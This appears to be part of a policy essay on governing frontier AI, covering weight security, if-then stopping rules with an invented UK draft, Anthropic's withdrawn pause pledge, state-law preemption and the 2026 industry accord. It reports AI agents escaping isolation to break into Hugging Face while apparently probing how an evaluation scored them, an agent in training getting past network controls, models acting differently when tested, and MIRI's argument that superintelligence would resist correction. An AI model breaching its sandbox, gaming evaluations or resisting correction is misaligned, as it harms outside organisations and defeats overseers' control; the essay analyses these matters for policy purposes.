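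**It slows safety research.** Researchers who study a model's dangers often need deeper access than ordinary users get, and strict divisions between teams may stop them from seeing how a problem arose. Carefully designed software can let them run experiments on the weights without being able to copy them. Secrecy about methods is a more serious problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that would have given a thief a lasting advantage. If its inventors had kept it secret, rivals would have built models that were less capable but also less well aligned. Companies and governments should therefore expect to publish most alignment methods and require a specific reason for each exception.

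**Strict security can keep outsiders from checking a company's work.** A company can refuse an auditor or a journalist by citing security, whether or not the reason is genuine. Employees may also hesitate to report a danger if their managers treat every disclosure as a leak. A good standard can prevent much of this by specifying who must have access as well as who must not. The October practices recommend outside auditors, and the 2026 study includes whistleblower protection in its second level. A law that requires strong security should also give cleared government testers a right of entry, so that a company cannot cite security to refuse testing.

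**Security requirements favour large companies.** Much of the cost of security is the same whatever the size of the business. A programme that costs $40 million a year takes 2% of a $2 billion budget but 40% of a $100 million one. Rules based on how dangerous a model is would spare most small companies, whose models would attract few determined thieves. But a small company that does build a very dangerous model needs as much protection as a large one, even if it can't afford it, because a thief can do as much harm with its weights. The government could rent space in a secure data centre to such companies. That would cost money, but it would preserve competition better than either an unaffordable duty or an exemption.

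Information security does nothing about open models, since anyone can download their weights. It protects only the lead that closed models have over open ones, so it becomes less valuable as that lead shrinks. If open models caught up completely, spending on SL4 and SL5 security for weights would be hard to justify, and the money would be better spent on defences against misuse, such as better protection for hospitals and electricity companies. Publishing weights removes the same choices as a theft, so a developer that plans to release them should have them tested for dangerous abilities first.

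## Deciding in advance when stronger measures begin

A government can hire specialists, test models and protect secrets for years without ever deciding that it is time for binding limits. After each new warning, some people will want to act and others will ask for more evidence, and they can keep asking indefinitely. On 2 December 2026, three American security bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to hurry their move to stronger encryption. Technology companies supported the call (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Supporters of limits on AI can cite the discoveries and opponents can cite the reassurance, and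 neither side has to change its mind unless both agreed beforehand what kind of discovery would be serious enough to justify limits.

More research does not always settle how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end (Anthropic, 2026). If a trial takes nine months and a better model comes out every four months, a minister who insists on a finished trial of the newest model will never get one.

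A government that waits therefore needs a stopping rule, which sets out in advance what evidence will be enough to trigger stronger measures. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the commitments that people might have written in 2020. One would have been to pause if AI systems showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and the post argues that they have now done so or come very close. Companies did not pause, which might be reasonable, because someone writing in 2020 could easily have set the threshold too low. But people who think a condition is wrong should change it openly, and give their reasons, before an AI system meets it.

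### From a warning to a rule

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a named measure takes effect once a named condition is met. Karnofsky helped METR develop this kind of stopping rule in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can accept the same commitment, because those who expect it soon think the protections will start soon, and those who doubt it expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

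In his main example, stronger measures begin when a model could guide a malicious person to a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. At that point, the company could offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

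Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model meets this condition. Testers can instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a text chat, to learn where novices most need help. The simplest method is a written test. Because it is easier than the real task, a low score is reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model meets the condition. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the protections when tests indicate that the capability is near.

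By December of that year, Karnofsky (2024) saw significant interest in such commitments among governments and industry leaders. Transformer describes a similar proposal from a group of researchers, who want governments to decide in advance which policy responses should follow from which possible conditions, including harms that have already happened.

Karnofsky's formula covers the condition and the consequence. A government also has to settle who checks whether the condition is met, who decides, how quickly the measure starts and when it ends. Here is an invented draft for the UK.

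| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | With its safeguards switched off, a model takes over a defended test network in at least 5 of 20 attempts |
| Who measures | AISI, which receives the model 30 days before its planned release |
| Who decides | The minister responsible for AI, within seven days of the result. If the minister does nothing, the measure starts anyway |
| What follows | The company may not release the model or its weights until an outside team has tried and failed to make it attack a network, and the company's security meets RAND's SL3 |
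| By when | The hold on release starts at once. The company has 90 days to reach SL3 and pays a fine if it misses the deadline |
| How it lapses | Each hold ends after six months unless AISI repeats the test and gets the same result. The whole rule expires after three years unless Parliament renews it |

The third row makes this a stopping rule rather than a statement of concern. A minister who wants to wait can still cancel the hold, but has to publish the reasons and say what further evidence would be enough to justify a hold. The fine is there because a thief can steal a model even if the company has not released it.

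Parliament would have to pass a law first, since AISI tests models only with the companies' permission. The rule would also do little if a company published the weights in another country, so the UK would need its allies to adopt a similar rule. The condition should be public so that companies can prepare for it and voters can tell if the government ignores it. The US government took the opposite approach in August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

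### Three ways the draft could go wrong

Suppose a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts over the long run is tolerable, and one that succeeds in 40% is dangerous. The tolerable model has about a 4% chance of reaching five successes in 20 attempts by luck. If AISI tested 30 such models a year, it would hold back about one by mistake, and the company would lose some weeks of sales, which seems acceptable. If the consequence were an end to all training, a 4% chance of error would be much too high, so a harsher measure needs more attempts or a second kind of evidence.

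The dangerous model has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. With only ten attempts and a limit of three, that chance would be about 17%, which is a good reason to run 20. But most missed signals will probably have other causes. Testers may not find the tools and instructions that bring out a model's full ability, the model may behave differently when it detects a test, or the danger may come from something that nobody tests.

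A second condition, based on events, would catch some of what the tests miss. If AI agents break into an outside organization's computers without authorization, the company that runs them would have to cut them off from outside networks within 24 hours. The minister would then have a week to decide whether to hold back the model. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That would have met this condition without any argument about test scores.

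Suppose a model succeeds in exactly five of 20 attempts, and the company claims that other testers would get a lower figure. The rule could give either side five days to ask for 20 more attempts by an allied country's institute, with a limit of nine successes in all 40. If every model went through 40 attempts, the chance of each kind of error would be below 2%. The model should stay on hold during the second test so that the company can't release it before the dispute is settled. The test should also have a deadline of perhaps three weeks, since either side could otherwise prolong the dispute for months.

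Extra attempts do not help when people disagree about what to measure. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly results in large part from AI doing the research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, described at the start, was just below a doubling, with wide uncertainty on either side. METR's measure may not match Anthropic's exactly, but if the two are close, nobody can say with confidence whether the company has crossed the threshold. A law could reduce this problem by setting two thresholds. An estimated 1.5-fold speed-up might trigger an outside audit, which does little damage if the estimate is wrong, while more burdensome measures would require stronger evidence.

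### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made one of the clearest if-then commitments in the industry. From 2023 it promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

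Anthropic's longer explanation is more useful to anyone writing such rules. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them, so its case for action was weak. It might also have been impossible for one company to provide the protections planned for later levels. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises to follow some of the recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

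The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The timing lends their view some support. Karnofsky had suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a developer outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It changed the promise because it expected trouble, not because a rival had already forced it to choose. In the company's defence, withdrawing a promise early is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure.

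The critics' wider conclusion goes too far. While the old policy was in force, Anthropic developed better filters against weapons requests and, in May 2025, switched on its stricter protections even though it was unsure whether its models needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. This is mostly one company's account of its own history, but it fits Karnofsky's 2024 view that voluntary commitments were useful for trying things out but should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Anthropic dropped the commitment that might have let its rivals overtake it and kept those it could meet without that risk. A law that bound all the leading companies would remove much of this reason for dropping commitments, at least among companies within the law's reach.

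### Powers that expire, and powers for emergencies

If-then rules need definitions that officials can update, which usually means a legislature lets an agency write them. This has become riskier in the United States because, as Winter and Bullock point out, the Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress can leave to agencies. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying the capability, such as the ability to take over a defended network, and letting the agency choose only the test for it.

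The definition also has to cover modified models. The EU's rules on the riskiest general-purpose AI apply to models, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could exploit the same ambiguity in the British draft by altering a model after the test and calling it an update. If the duty falls on the company and covers any version that performs at least as well as the one AISI tested, it applies whatever the company calls that version.

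Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad rule, but they can also end a good one at the wrong moment. To end a rule that expires in three years, its opponents need only block its renewal. The draft therefore sets a short term for each hold, which a repeated test can extend, and a longer term for the rule as a whole. Parliament should debate renewal at least six months before the rule expires, while AISI still has the staff to run the tests.

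Emergency powers are the most dangerous of these tools. A government may need to order a company to switch off a model within hours, before a legislature could meet. Winter and Bullock regard the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic during a contract dispute as an abuse of such powers. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to use the measures the department took or threatened, such as shutting a company out of defence supply chains or forcing it to change a model.

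A narrow law could keep most of the benefit. It would list the orders that officials may give, such as disconnecting a model or preserving evidence, and require a body outside the department giving the order to confirm that an event named in the law had happened, such as agents spreading to servers nobody had rented for them. Each order would end after 14 days unless the legislature voted to extend it, and a court would hear the company's objections within the first week. A contract dispute could not justify an order, because no such event would have occurred.

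These limits would protect much less against a leader who controls the body that confirms the event. This is a concern in the United States, where the government planned in October to move senior staff of its testing centre into the White House. Requiring a second confirmation from an office that answers to Congress would help. Winter and Bullock would add a ban on officials using AI systems that do not reliably refuse illegal orders. The ban would make some abuses harder, but developers would still have to train models to recognize illegal orders, and even lawyers may disagree during a crisis about whether an order is illegal.

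### Whether Congress should override state laws

Federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call preemption, and so can close off stronger measures that states might want later. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to Winter and Bullock, the ban would have been the first time Congress overrode nearly all state laws on a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it. They want Congress to replace state laws one subject at a time, so that a federal rule on transparency, for example, displaces only state rules on transparency.

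President Trump then sought some of the same result without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. These steps, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), had not produced a statute by the end of November. Federal pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado, which replaced its AI Act with a weaker version in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

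Companies have a fair complaint about 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that differing state definitions of AI products create uncertainty and that small businesses suffer most. His group's estimate of the benefits is less convincing than this argument. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure is mostly a forecast of economic growth based on the group's own assumptions.

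A short ban on state AI laws closes off fewer options than a long one. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a House draft that would have let state powers return after three years. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". AISI's figures on hacking support him. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in three years.

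By December the debate had moved towards "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and stronger state laws stay in force. Representative Trahan published an outline of her revised FRONTIER Act using this approach on 19 November. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states govern how people use AI in areas that states already oversee, while the federal government handles national and international risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). A floor keeps more options open than a ban on state laws, but somebody has to decide which law is stronger. A state might require companies to report an incident within 72 hours where federal law gives them 15 days, but define an incident so narrowly that it receives fewer reports. Congress could prevent many lawsuits by having courts compare each duty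 separately.

### The Hugging Face break-in and what followed

The dispute over timing changed in the summer of 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. It thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the incident as the most prominent in a wave of breaches by AI agents.

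Companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, it paused training and most tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got past network controls. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Companies can evidently stop when they are worried enough. But OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has met that condition.

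Calls for a slower pace also came from inside the industry, including a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed placing outside evaluators within companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. The second step may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to slow down. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind. Governments may therefore have to permit coordination even if they do not want to require it.

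On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee at each company oversee the work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and it says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

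At a later meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether each company has named an auditor, which makes the accord better than a general promise. But it lacks the most important parts of an if-then commitment. It doesn't specify any finding that would require a company to hold back a model, or any consequence for a company that ignores its auditor.

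### Has the time come?

People who would leave matters largely to AI companies think reputation, existing law and fear of lawsuits give the companies enough reason to be careful. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, adds that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He has also opened an investigation into several of the leading companies, so this position does not mean leaving them alone. It does depend on whether companies will stay careful when that means losing their lead. The pauses in August and September suggest they sometimes will, at least for a few weeks. What happened to Anthropic's pledge is stronger evidence that they won't, because the company believed in the danger and had made a public promise, but still would not accept being the only one to stop.

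Supporters of continued preparation, such as Winter and Bullock, expect clearer evidence to arrive while governments can still use it. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Investigators found out what the agents had done, and the new Congress will have more information than the old one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new House caucus on AI safety plans to help assess the causes of future incidents. But an incident that people notice and survive is little evidence that the next one will be as mild. Preparation is also slow, and if superintelligence arrives as soon as Christiano thinks possible, much of the work described in the earlier sections will finish too late.

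Others would build the means to slow AI down without using them yet. A government would need to know where large numbers of AI chips are, be able to check what a data centre is doing, and have the legal power to order a stop. Some of these means are being developed for other reasons. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips after a scandal over chip sales to China. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

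This position depends on how much warning there will be compared with how long the controls take to build. If a system for checking data centres takes two years to build and a clear warning comes six months before the danger, a government that starts building only then will be 18 months late. One that has already built the system could use most of the six months to negotiate and act. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* quotes a critic who objects that such plans mean racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The objection is strong if AI could become uncontrollable between one test and the next, and weaker if capabilities grow steadily enough for a buffer to work. The controls could also help a government dominate its own AI industry, so they need the same limits as emergency powers.

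The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Its researchers argue that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than humans reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. They expect such a system to resist correction and probably cause human extinction, leaving no chance to learn from the first serious failure. On this view, waiting for a decisive warning is a mistake because the first one may be the catastrophe itself. It also follows that if superintelligence would kill everyone, a country would gain nothing by building it before a rival does.

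MIRI's conclusion follows fairly directly if it is right about how hard alignment is, but specialists disagree widely about that. The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of the argument, because agents that were supposed to be isolated pursued a goal nobody had intended, against a real company. The incident does not show that more capable systems would be impossible to correct, since OpenAI contained these. A halt also depends on whether the United States, China and others could check that everyone had stopped. MIRI wants a halt to cover all countries, including the authoritarian states that worry Winter and Bullock, so the disagreement is about whether governments would sign such an agreement and whether inspectors could detect cheating.

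Some people want binding limits well short of a halt, such as approval before release or compulsory security standards. They need to believe only that the danger is serious, that companies will not do enough by themselves, and that officials can apply the rules competently. The first two beliefs are easier to defend after 2026 than before it. The third is the weakest, because the American testing centre is small and has had little stable leadership. A law could therefore start with reporting duties and a few simple security rules, then require approval before release once the centre could test models on time.

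In the United States, any such law would also have to pass under a divided government. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, so most bills will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and, with a full House voting, about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. An if-then law might attract more Republicans than an immediate limit, because legislators who doubt the danger would not expect the restriction to take effect.
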